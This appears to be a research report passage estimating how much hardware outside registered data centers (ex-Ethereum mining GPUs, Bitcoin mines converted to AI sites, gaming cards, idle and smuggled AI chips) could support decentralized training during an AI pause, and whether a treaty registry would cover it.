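People contribute far more hardware when someone pays them. The volunteer project Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its pandemic peak, while Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had something like 20 million in 2022. At the time, Ethereum used proof of work, in which computers called miners raced to guess a number that let them add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner received new coins. On September 15, 2022, in a change called the Merge, the network switched to proof of stake, in which people who put up large holdings of the currency update the ledger and guessing earns nothing. Millions of GPUs lost their main use that day, eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out and demand for AI hardware rose sharply.

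### Estimating the size of the fleet

Nobody counted the GPUs, but the network's hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, can be calculated from the difficulty of the guessing game. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 873.9 trillion guesses per second a week before Ethereum stopped mining. Dividing that by the hash rate of a typical card gives the approximate number of cards, so the result depends on which card is assumed to be typical.

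*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), later updated to cover the Merge, collected hundreds of benchmarks. The median card drew 109 watts. By September 2022, typical hardware made 0.48 million guesses per second per watt, so a card drawing 109 watts would make about 52 million guesses per second. McDonald also identified the hardware of about 6,000 working machines in late 2021. These made only 0.38 million guesses per second per watt, because many miners still used older cards. At the slow end, *Green NFTs* (2022) lists the AMD RX 590, a 2018 gaming card, at 27 million guesses per second.

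| Assumed typical card | Guesses per second | Number of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest cards | 100 million | 8.7 million |
| Median power, benchmark efficiency | 52 million | 16.7 million |
| Median power, efficiency in actual use | 41 million | 21.1 million |
| AMD RX 590 | 27 million | 32 million |

The first and last rows assume that every miner owned the same card, either a very good one or a rather old one, so the true figure is probably near 17 to 21 million. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* equates the hash rate to that of 9.5 million RTX 3080s but gives 20 million mixed cards as the more likely figure. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) also gives roughly 20 million. All these figures are somewhat too high, because a few miners used machines built only for Ethereum's calculation. Each 10% of the hash rate that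 came from such machines lowers the estimate by about 2 million GPUs.

Most of the cards were in multi-card rigs, not gaming PCs. In McDonald's data from one mining pool, rigs with around six cards supplied 74% of the hash rate, and machines with a single card supplied 3%.

Before the Merge, miners earned 2 to 3 cents a day for each million guesses per second, according to HIVE Blockchain Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2023). A median card therefore brought in $1.05 to $1.57 a day, and the whole fleet $17 million to $26 million. At those rates, hiring the fleet for 80 days, about as long as the Covenant-72B run, would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion.

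### Where the cards went

Many miners first tried other cryptocurrencies that GPUs could still mine. Kiffer and colleagues found that, at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate had moved to 20 such coins. The hash rate of the largest, Ethereum Classic, rose from 50 trillion guesses per second to 308 trillion. But these coins paid out roughly the same total rewards as before, now split among many more miners. Within a day, mining Ethereum Classic was unprofitable even with new hardware and electricity under 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*. Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor estimated that 20–30% of miners had shut down.

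Five months after Ethereum stopped mining, at least 12% of its old hash rate was still mining other coins, or some 2 to 2.5 million cards if GPUs supplied all of it. Earnings per hash had fallen by 87.7%. A median card made 13 to 19 cents a day and used about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, so its owner could break even only if electricity cost no more than roughly 4 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some owners kept mining at a loss because they hoped the coins would rise in value, wanted the heat, or believed in the cause.

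These miners matter for leakage because they show how little payment people will accept once they own the hardware. At the 2023 rates, 12% of the fleet cost about $20 million to $30 million for 80 days. An organization pooling old GPUs during a pause might pay little more than the electricity bill, if the GPUs were good enough for training.

The other 15 million or more cards stopped mining, and there is no reliable record of how many went where. Miners sold many of them. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) attributes falling prices partly to miners selling cards before the Merge, and many models had halved in price since January. The mining cards that Nvidia sold without video outputs were harder to resell. McDonald estimates from Nvidia's sales that these cards could supply 28 trillion guesses per second, about 3% of the network's total.

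### What Hive and Hut 8 did with theirs

Large mining companies had the strongest reason to try AI, and they had to publish their results. HIVE, a Canadian company, owned 38,000 Nvidia GPUs in July 2023, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. After the Merge, it switched about 25 megawatts of GPUs to mining whichever coin paid best. By June 2023, those GPUs were earning $60–80 per megawatt-hour.

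*HIVE Announces Quarterly Revenue of $14.3 Million* (2023) reports that about 450 of HIVE Blockchain Technologies' GPUs were earning up to $3,500 a day from computing work other than mining. That is nearly $8 a day per card, compared with about 34 cents from mining at the same power. These cards were only 1.2% of the company's fleet. HIVE described them as data-center grade, and its engineers had spent six months working out how to run such jobs reliably.

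According to HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2024), by mid-2024 the company was renting out H100s and professional cards with 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory, mainly for running and fine-tuning language models. It had put them in proper servers in better data centers. Meanwhile, the GPUs that had been mining other coins at a site in Sweden were offline, and Bitcoin machines were using their 6 megawatts.

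HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) reported about 5,500 GPUs in its cloud business. Even if all of them were old mining cards, they would make up only 14% of the 2023 fleet, and the real share must be lower because the company has since bought H100s and H200s. Its computing revenue grew to $19.5 million in the year to March 2026, compared with $278.3 million from mining. The company credits that growth to the new H200s and strong demand on rental marketplaces.

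Hut 8, another Canadian miner, spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, which McDonald estimates bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards. A month before the Merge, it installed 180 Nvidia GPUs that could switch from mining to AI or visual effects, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. A year later, Hut 8 (2023) reported quarterly computing revenue of $4.5 million, up from $4.4 million. If the company moved many mining cards to AI work, those cards earned very little.

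HIVE could make over 20 times as much from AI and similar work as from mining, so it would presumably have moved more than 450 cards to that work if customers had wanted them. This is good evidence that ordinary mining cards could not compete with data-center GPUs. It is weaker evidence about a pause, when those GPUs would be idle and people who wanted to train a model might settle for worse hardware. It is also weaker because most of the software for training over slow connections did not exist in 2022. DiLoCo, for example, came out only in late 2023.

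### Why mining rigs are bad at training

Memory is the biggest problem. Two 8-gigabyte cards, the RTX 3070 and the RX 580, made up about 24% of GPUs in November 2021 statistics from the mining software HiveOS, which McDonald cites. At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-gigabyte card can train at most 500 million parameters. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo don't help with this, but pipeline parallelism does, because it splits a model's layers across cards. Each card could hold one or perhaps two layers 4,096 wide, so one copy of a 32-layer model would need 16 to 32 cards, or three to six rigs.

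The cards in a rig also have slow connections to each other. A gaming PC or server usually connects a GPU to the motherboard through 16 data lanes, while mining rigs often use one. In the version common at the time, one lane carries about 1 gigabyte per second. That is enough for mining because the card receives a short description of the puzzle and sends back a number. In training, sending the 67 megabytes of activations in Snewin's example would take about 0.07 seconds, nearly as long as an RTX 3090 might take to compute the layer. Subspace compression would shrink the message about 100-fold, so low-communication training largely solves this problem.

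Mining rigs have little system memory and weak processors. McDonald found that everything in a dedicated rig apart from the GPUs might use as little as 20 watts. Rigs therefore can't easily move part of the training load out of GPU memory, as a PC can. On a six-card rig with each card training a billion parameters, that part would take up 72 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, and miners typically installed less than a tenth of that. Owners could add memory, but many would also need a new motherboard and processor.

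Internet connections vary more. Mining uses almost no bandwidth, so owners had no reason to pay for a fast connection, and hundreds of rigs in a warehouse may share a single line. Low-communication training methods reduce the traffic but still need more bandwidth than mining does. Storage hardly matters, because a rig can download text as it trains and delete it afterward. Text takes up about 4 bytes per token, so a rig that trains on 10,000 tokens per second needs to download only 40 kilobytes per second.

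None of these methods makes the chips faster. Ethereum mining speed depended mainly on how quickly a card could read its memory, so miners could do well with cards that are slow at AI arithmetic. AMD cards made up 45% of the GPUs in the HiveOS data, and AMD's gaming cards of that period lack the matrix units that speed up training on newer chips.

Some miners had better equipment. TechPowerUp carried an announcement that Hut 8 was buying servers that could hold four Nvidia mining cards or four A100s. Turning a server with mining cards into a good AI server meant replacing the cards, which were the part that a pool of old mining hardware would try to reuse.

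### CoreWeave bought new chips

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, is the best-known miner to have moved into AI. It began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). In 2022, Ethereum mining still provided $9.7 million, or 61% of its revenue (TheEnergyMag, *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin*, 2025). The company was already renting out GPUs for AI, so it had another business when the Merge ended Ethereum mining.

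CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, which it published when it went on the stock market in March 2025, shows how quickly the company then changed.

| Year | Revenue | Net cash spent on investments |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million | $79 million |
| 2023 | $229 million | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | $8.7 billion |

The investments went largely into GPUs, networking equipment and other infrastructure, and CoreWeave borrowed heavily to pay for them. Less than 1% of the three-year total dates from 2022. CoreWeave's revenue from sources other than mining was about $6 million that year. If old mining cards had earned all of that and still earned as much in 2024, they would have brought in about 0.3% of that year's revenue. By June 2023, CoreWeave had a cluster of H100s that set a record in a standard test of training speed, and by the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers.

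CoreWeave's AI business runs on data-center GPUs that it bought after it stopped mining. Mining may have given its founders useful experience and contacts, and the company later leased sites from Bitcoin miners. But its history isn't evidence that mining cards can train large models. A registry of large clusters would list CoreWeave's data centers, so they would not be a source of leakage.

### How much is still useful in 2026

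The cards are now at least four years old, and many are much older. Kiffer and colleagues compared 12 GPUs that websites recommended for Ethereum mining in 2022. Two of them, the GTX 1080 and RX 480, came out in 2016, and the current versions of Nvidia's and AMD's AI software no longer support them. Of the 12, only the RTX 3090 and RTX A5000 have 24 gigabytes of memory, the minimum for outside nodes in Pluralis-8B.

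There are no good figures on how many cards had that much memory or how many still work. If 3–5% of the fleet had 24 gigabytes and half of those cards survive, then

17–21 million × 3–5% × 50% ≈ 250,000 to 500,000

would meet the Pluralis requirement for GPU memory. This is a rough guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If half of the other cards also survive, there are another 8 to 10 million, mostly with 8 to 16 gigabytes. The newer ones could each train a layer or two of a model, or run a small model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

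The draft treaty would cover some of the remaining GPUs. More than 160 cards with 8 gigabytes each would exceed its memory limit, so a warehouse with 27 six-card rigs (162 such cards) would have to register. The treaty would not cover cards that miners sold to gamers. Any count of gaming GPUs already includes those that are still in use, so adding the old mining fleet to it would count many cards twice.

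## Bitcoin mining sites converted to AI data centers

Unlike the GPUs once used to mine Ethereum, Bitcoin mining machines can't run AI training software, because their chips compute only a hash function called SHA-256. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. The machine takes an 80-byte summary of the next batch of transactions, hashes it twice and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the machine changes a counter in the summary and tries again.

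Bitcoin mining chips are wired to add whole numbers and shuffle their bits in a fixed order, and software can't change this. Training an AI model requires multiplying large tables of decimal numbers while keeping billions of weights in memory. The chips have no circuits for this multiplication and almost no memory, so their speed in FLOP per second is effectively zero.

The Bitcoin network's hash rate can give a misleading impression of its capacity for AI training. In early August 2026, the network computed about 903 exahashes (903 × 10^18 hashes) per second, as Bizouati-Kennedy reports in *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (2026). It finds a block about every ten minutes, so each block takes roughly 5 × 10^23 hashes. That is close to the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B, but the machines that computed those hashes could not have done any of that training.

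### Turning a mine into a data center

AI companies want the miners' sites mainly because they already have grid power. Securing a gigawatt of it can take more than four years in most American states, according to *Bitcoin Miners Control 27GW of Power Amid AI Boom, Says Bernstein*, which covers a May 2026 note from the investment research firm Bernstein. Blockport's *AWS, Microsoft Lease Miner Power for AI Data Centers* lists land, substations and long-term power rights as other assets that carry over. Some permits and staff may carry over too.

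Mines and AI data centers use electricity differently. A mine can shut down whenever power is expensive, and Riot, one of the largest American miners, received $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in the third quarter of 2026. Bizouati-Kennedy reports that AI tenants typically require their servers to be available at least 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. A conversion therefore involves several changes:

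1. The miner switches off its machines and sells them or moves them elsewhere.
2. Builders put up new halls. Mining machines can run in sheds or shipping containers with large fans, which rarely suit AI servers. At its mining site in Corsicana, Texas, Riot Platforms (2025) started with two buildings for 112 megawatts of computers.
3. Electricians keep the substation but add batteries, generators and duplicate circuits, so that the servers can ride out a power failure.
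4. Engineers install liquid cooling. A rack of 72 GB300s, Nvidia chips that came out in 2025, draws well over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 35 mining machines, and air can't carry away that much heat from such a small space.
5. Network companies lay at least two separate fiber lines.
6. The tenant installs its AI chips, or the former miner buys chips and rents them out.

The table gives rough costs per megawatt, and the chips cost far more than everything else. The mining figures come from a 2024 investor update by the mining company IREN, quoted by Epoch AI. The AI building costs come from *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) by VanEck, an investment firm that may own shares in these companies. The chip costs assume H100s at about $31,000 each, based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 chips. They also assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including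 servers and cooling, so one megawatt powers about 700 chips.

| | Bitcoin mine | Converted mine | New AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | $0.75 million | $3–4 million | $10–12 million |
| Machines or chips | $1.3 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| Total | $2 million | $25–26 million | $32–34 million |

VanEck's low figure for conversions comes from Riot's first leases to the chipmaker AMD, for which Riot reused existing infrastructure. Larger projects may cost more. Riot expects to spend about $6 million per megawatt on a 910-megawatt project in Corsicana, with the tenant eventually bearing two-thirds of the cost, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026).

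Small conversions can be quick, but larger ones take longer. Riot announced its AMD lease in January 2026 and had delivered the first 25 megawatts by the end of June, as Riot Platforms (2026) reported. In the summer of 2026, Riot signed a lease for 191 megawatts in Rockdale, Texas, and it expects to deliver half in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. The first part of the Corsicana project should take ten months and the last part 20 months.

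### What the miners have signed

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that companies like Google and Amazon might doubt whether miners could turn their simple facilities into AI data centers. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, was then the only company taking up much of the miners' capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have since signed large contracts with miners.

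Core Scientific has made the most progress. It reported leases for about 1.1 gigawatts, worth over $24 billion (Core Scientific, 2026). It was charging customers for 485 megawatts in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026), and plans to stop mining by the end of the year. Hosting other companies' computers already provides 92% of its revenue, as Chowdhary notes in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026).

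The table lists the main contracts whose details are public. Megawatt figures generally refer to the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. The Core Scientific–CoreWeave contract value comes from Bernstein's count, as reported in *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). The CleanSpark details come from Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*.

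| Miner | Tenant | Megawatts | Value | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | 590 | $10 billion | most delivered, rest due by early 2027 | Core Scientific |
| Core Scientific | AMD | 530 | $14 billion | due 2027–2028 | Bizouati-Kennedy |
| IREN | Microsoft | 200 | $9.7 billion | chips due during 2026 | Blockport |
| Cipher | Amazon | 300 | $5.5 billion | delivery due from July 2026 | Blockport |
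| TeraWulf | Anthropic | 401 | $19 billion | due late 2027 to early 2028 | Bizouati-Kennedy |
| Riot | AMD | 50 | $0.7 billion | first half delivered | Riot Platforms |
| Riot (Rockdale) | unnamed AI lab | 191 | $9.1 billion | due December 2027 to June 2028 | Riot Platforms |
| Riot (Corsicana) | same AI lab | 910 | $28 billion | due September 2027 to July 2028 | 品傳媒 |
| CleanSpark | unnamed technology company | 175 | $6.6 billion | due from late 2027 | Davis Polk |

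Three of the largest contract holders are missing from the table. Applied Digital had the most in Bernstein's count, with contracts for 1,410 megawatts worth $36.2 billion. Hut 8 had 949 megawatts and $26.6 billion, and Galaxy had 526 megawatts and $15 billion. *Cipher Digital Books First AI Lease Revenue* (Griffith, 2026) reports that Cipher also has a 20-year lease at its Barber Lake site, now worth $9.1 billion, and received its first AI rent in the third quarter of 2026.

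The contract values cover different services. Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million a year per megawatt because IREN supplies the GPUs, while Anthropic will pay TeraWulf about $2.4 million, mostly for space and power. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) finds a similar gap in current revenue, with a median of about $175 per megawatt-hour for companies that rent out space and $941 for those that rent out GPUs. The newest Bitcoin machines earned $179 per megawatt-hour, so miners that switch to renting out space get steadier income but may not earn more.

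### How much of the industry has switched

By July 23, 2026, Bernstein had counted more than 20 contracts covering about 7.5 gigawatts, or about 5 gigawatts without cooling and other overhead. Miners had delivered about 600 megawatts, or 12% of the 5 gigawatts. VanEck in June and Bizouati-Kennedy in August both put the delivered share at about a quarter, perhaps because they counted different companies and leases than Bernstein did. VanEck expected the share to fall before it rose, because miners were signing leases faster than they could build.

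Core Scientific's AMD contract and Riot's two contracts with the unnamed lab came after Bernstein's count and add 1.6 gigawatts. They bring the total to about 9 gigawatts, a third of the 27 gigawatts that Bernstein said miners controlled in May. That figure probably includes power that miners have secured but don't yet use, since the whole Bitcoin network would draw only about 14 gigawatts at the efficiency IREN assumed. Miners have contracted a large share of their power to AI but have converted very little of it so far.

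The shift to AI is already visible in listed miners' hash rate, which fell by about 56 exahashes per second, or 15%, in the first half of 2026, compared with 10% for the whole network. Assuming the machines were as efficient as IREN's, that freed about 840 megawatts. TheEnergyMag believes much of that power is going to AI. Low Bitcoin prices also pushed miners to shut down machines.

Miners' revenue has shifted to AI more slowly than some investors expected. In April, Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) covered a forecast that AI would provide most of miners' revenue by the end of the year. In November, the share was about a third, according to *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026). The share varies widely by company. AI leases made up about 83% of TeraWulf's third-quarter sales (*TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7%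 as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales*, EconoTimes, 2026), while Riot still earned most of its revenue from mining.

### What Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy

Using Bitcoin and Folding@home as guides, Epoch AI estimated that today's largest decentralized training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. In December 2025, it valued the Bitcoin network's infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

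The $30 billion comes from multiplying Bitcoin's hash rate by what IREN said it cost to add one exahash per second:

943 exahashes per second × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

IREN's $30 million covers $18.9 million for mining machines and about $11.3 million for the site. At the same split, nearly $18 billion of the total would be for machines that can't train a model, and the remaining $10.6 billion for sites that would need new buildings and chips. The estimate also prices everything as new, although Riot, for example, writes off its machines over three years.

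The $30 billion figure is about right for a gigawatt of AI data center capacity. Buildings would cost $10–12 billion at VanEck's prices. The other $18–20 billion would buy about 600,000 H100s, which would draw 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts.

The comparison therefore measures how much a decentralized network can finance, not how much AI hardware is available. Bitcoin attracted the money by paying miners 3.125 new bitcoins about every ten minutes, or 164,000 a year, worth about $12 billion at the average price in the third quarter of 2026. A training network would need a comparable source of income for years, but Covenant-72B's organizers paid participants in a token that lost a fifth of its value in a few hours. The network would also have to buy hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which would be difficult during a pause if governments were watching sales.

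Even a training network with enough money and chips might not consist of scattered hardware. Anyone can mine Bitcoin, but large sites are cheaper to run. VanEck's figures for four listed companies (MARA, CleanSpark, Riot and HIVE) add up to 190 exahashes per second, about a fifth of the Bitcoin network. If a training network developed the same way, much of its hardware would be in large buildings that a registry could cover.

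### Would a registry cover the converted sites?

Converted mines are data centers, so a pause on industrial compute would apply to them, but a registry might not find them all. The large ones are far above the draft treaty's limit. AMD's smallest site with Core Scientific, in Auburn, Alabama, will have 32 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026). That could power about 22,000 H100s, 1,400 times the limit.

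A higher threshold could miss some of them. AMD's other four sites range from 82 to 185 megawatts. If all five held H100s, only the largest, in Pecos, Texas, would have exceeded the revoked US order's reporting threshold of roughly 100,000 chips. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so more of the sites would pass that threshold in practice. Still, a registry with such a high threshold should add up all the sites one company uses.

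Listed companies would have trouble hiding a large conversion because they tell investors where their sites are, how much power each one has and when it will open. Lenders also keep records, and TeraWulf, for example, had $5.7 billion of debt according to CoinShares, an investment firm cited by Bizouati-Kennedy. Chip sellers know who bought their products. But public documents don't always name the tenant. Riot describes its largest customer only as a leading frontier AI lab. A registry would therefore need the names of both the building's owner and whoever controls the chips.

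Small private miners publish much less. One megawatt, enough for about 285 mining machines, could power 700 H100s. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could match Covenant-72B's total compute in about eight days and reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites of this size, and a mine already has an ordinary reason to use a lot of power and give off heat. But the miner would still need about $22 million worth of AI chips, so records of chip sales would help inspectors more than a list of mines.

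Mining may also move to countries where outside inspectors have less access. VanEck (2026) expects government-owned miners to replace American companies as they switch to AI. Under the draft treaty, a government that secretly put AI chips in its own mines would be responsible for reporting itself, so other countries would have to rely on inspections or export records to detect the chips.

A registry that lists only chips would miss buildings that have power but no chips yet. In July 2026, miners had signed contracts for about 4.4 gigawatts that they had not yet delivered, enough for roughly 3 million H100s. If a pause began while many of these buildings stood ready, chips from warehouses or canceled orders could still be installed in them. Governments could prevent this by registering large power connections as well as chips, and some already regulate data centers by their power use. That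 month, New York's governor stopped new permits for data centers above 50 megawatts for a year. With a similar rule for existing mines, inspectors would know which empty buildings to check during a pause.

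## Counts of consumer and idle hardware

By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Gaming GPUs in use may number around 200 million. But a typical one is about a thirtieth as fast as an H100, it is often switched off, and its owner may not want to lend it. The amount of idle hardware is therefore much smaller than the total, and an organizer could get only a small part of what is idle.

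### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's December 2025 count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents is useful for comparison but dated. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million in operation, assuming that chips go into use three months after they are sold.

Sales data give a rough figure for late 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, implies that about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. That is 26% a quarter, so the first three quarters of 2026 would have added

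4.5 million × (1.26 + 1.58 + 1.99) ≈ 22 million.

Assuming the same delay between sale and use, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026. This estimate fits Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year and that quarterly shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents, about twice the level of late 2025. Its Nvidia figures leave out gaming GPUs, so consumer hardware comes on top of the 42 million.

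### What a gaming card is worth

Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations per second, which looks faster than an H100's 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. The two figures measure different things. The 4090's assumes 8-bit numbers. It also assumes sparsity, meaning that half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip can skip them, which is not the case in ordinary training. And it assumes that the card adds up its products in 16 bits. Training usually needs 32-bit sums to keep rounding errors small, and Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in that mode. Each correction halves the figure:

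1,321 ÷ 2 (no sparsity) ÷ 2 (16-bit numbers) ÷ 2 (32-bit sums) ≈ 165 trillion FLOP per second

165 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.17 H100-equivalents

Six 4090s therefore match the speed of one H100, although they can draw about four times as much power. The advertised figure would make one 4090 equal to 1.3 H100s, which is eight times too high. The error is larger for the RTX 5090, whose advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second assumes sparsity and 4-bit numbers. Its comparable speed is about 210 trillion, or 0.21 H100-equivalents.

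Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by dense 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit. The choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed of most chips. The precision of the sums matters more. In its faster mode, the 4090 is worth a third of an H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* scores chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits. It defines AI chips as those that score at least 4,000 and are dense enough. An H100 scores about 15,800. A 4090 in its faster mode scores about 5,300, so this definition includes it even though it is a gaming card.

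The calculation of H100-equivalents does not include memory. An RTX 4060, a mainstream card from 2023, counts as about 0.03 H100-equivalents. Thirty-three of them have the speed of one H100 and more than three times its memory, but that memory is split into 8 gigabytes per card.

### How many gaming GPUs are in use

A count can start from shipment figures and the Steam hardware survey, but both need adjusting. Shipments include cards that have since broken or been put away. Steam, the largest online store for PC games, asks a sample of its users each month what hardware they have. The survey shows what share of them own each card model, but not how many cards exist, and it misses people who don't use Steam.

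If 40 million desktop cards sell each year and each stays in use for five years, 200 million are in use. Both inputs are round assumptions. Counting gaming laptops would raise the total, while cards that fail early would lower it. The split by memory in the next table is also an assumption, which a current survey could replace. The speeds are rough averages for each group.

| Memory | Typical cards | Assumed number in use | H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents |
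|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 GB | GTX 1060 (2016), GTX 1650 (2019) | 60 million | 0.005 | 0.3 million |
| 8–11 GB | RTX 3070 (2020), RTX 4060 (2023) | 80 million | 0.03 | 2.4 million |
| 12–16 GB | RTX 3060 (2021), RTX 5070 (2025) | 54 million | 0.06 | 3.2 million |
| 24 GB or more | RTX 3090 (2020), RTX 4090 (2022), RTX 5090 (2025) | 6 million | 0.15 | 0.9 million |
| All | | 200 million | 0.034 | 6.8 million |

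That is a lot of compute in theory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If gaming GPUs counted in full, switching off every AI chip in the world would cut the combined compute of AI chips and gaming GPUs by only 86%, short of the 90% that Buterin wanted. But cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, the minimum for outside nodes in Pluralis-8B, add only about 2% to the stock of AI chips.

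A separate estimate implies a similar order of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track AI chips, and reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. All of them together could then train 10 to 20 such models at once. If each run needed as much hardware as the largest data center of mid-2025, about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, the total would be 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Plan A's estimate may assume a different training run, and it seems to allow for losses from linking the devices, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

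### Phones, laptops and desktops with shared memory

Five billion phones that each sustained 2 trillion FLOP per second would equal 10 million H100s, but matching one H100 would take nearly 500 phones, each on its own wireless connection. A phone has no fan, so it slows down within minutes of heavy work. A 15 watt-hour battery would last three hours at 5 watts, so the phone would have to stay plugged in. If the owner's apps left 4 gigabytes of memory free, the phone could train 250 million parameters at 16 bytes each, which is less than a single layer of Pluralis-8B.

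Ordinary laptops and office PCs have more memory and better cooling, but weak graphics processors. If there are 1.5 billion of them and they average 1 trillion FLOP per second each, they add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Thin laptops overheat, and their owners would notice the noise.

Desktops with unified memory, which the processor and GPU share, have more memory than gaming cards but less computing speed. In 2025, Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on one machine. But its GPU performs only about 30 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take nearly three centuries. These machines are much better suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Two million of them would provide about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

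### Idle time in data centers

Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods, but gives no measurement. "Idle" can mean that a chip has no customer, that its customer's program is waiting for data, or that the chip is running but performing far fewer operations than its peak speed allows. Epoch AI assumes that a frontier data center achieves 30% of its peak speed in training, but no one else can use the other 70%, because the chips' memory is full and their arithmetic units are waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips.

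The largest companies probably have few chips without a customer. Most leading AI companies say they want more chips than they can buy, and when SpaceX had spare capacity, it rented some to Anthropic and Google. The largest pool of unused hardware may be chips that have been sold but are not yet running. If Epoch AI's assumed delay is right, about 4 million H100-equivalents had left the factory but were not yet running at the end of 2025. A registry that starts from sales records would include these chips, which a list of working clusters would miss.

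A pause would cover spare hours in a registered data center, because the registry lists machines, not the jobs they run. If a company had been lending its idle cluster to a decentralized run at night, that would end when the authorities ordered the cluster to shut down. If a pause banned training but let companies keep serving their existing models, someone could use quiet hours for secret training. But that would be a violation at a known address, which inspectors could visit, and not leakage from hardware outside the registry.

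Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Much of the rest belongs to other companies with large data centers. Nobody knows how much compute is in university departments and small offices, in amounts below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If it is 1% of the late-2026 stock, that is 420,000 H100-equivalents, which would be far more useful for training than gaming hardware with the same nominal compute.

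### Old and smuggled AI chips

Professional chips can also leave large data centers. The quarterly sales listed in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about a million A100s and A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) in 2022 and 2023. Together they are equivalent to about 320,000 H100s. Each has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Under the draft treaty's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, an owner could keep sixteen of the 80-gigabyte chips in one place, although their combined speed is only about 5 H100-equivalents.

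Developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release, and the A100 came out in 2020. But chips stay in wide use for other work after that, so there is no reason to expect them all to reach the second-hand market at once. A pause could increase or reduce second-hand sales, since owners would want to sell their idled chips and the authorities would want to stop them from doing so.

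Smuggled chips are already missing from official sales records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centers, because buyers can use them there, and a Chinese government that joined a pause could look for them there. But together they may rival all the world's 24-gigabyte gaming cards in peak speed, and they are much easier to train on.

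### Rental marketplaces

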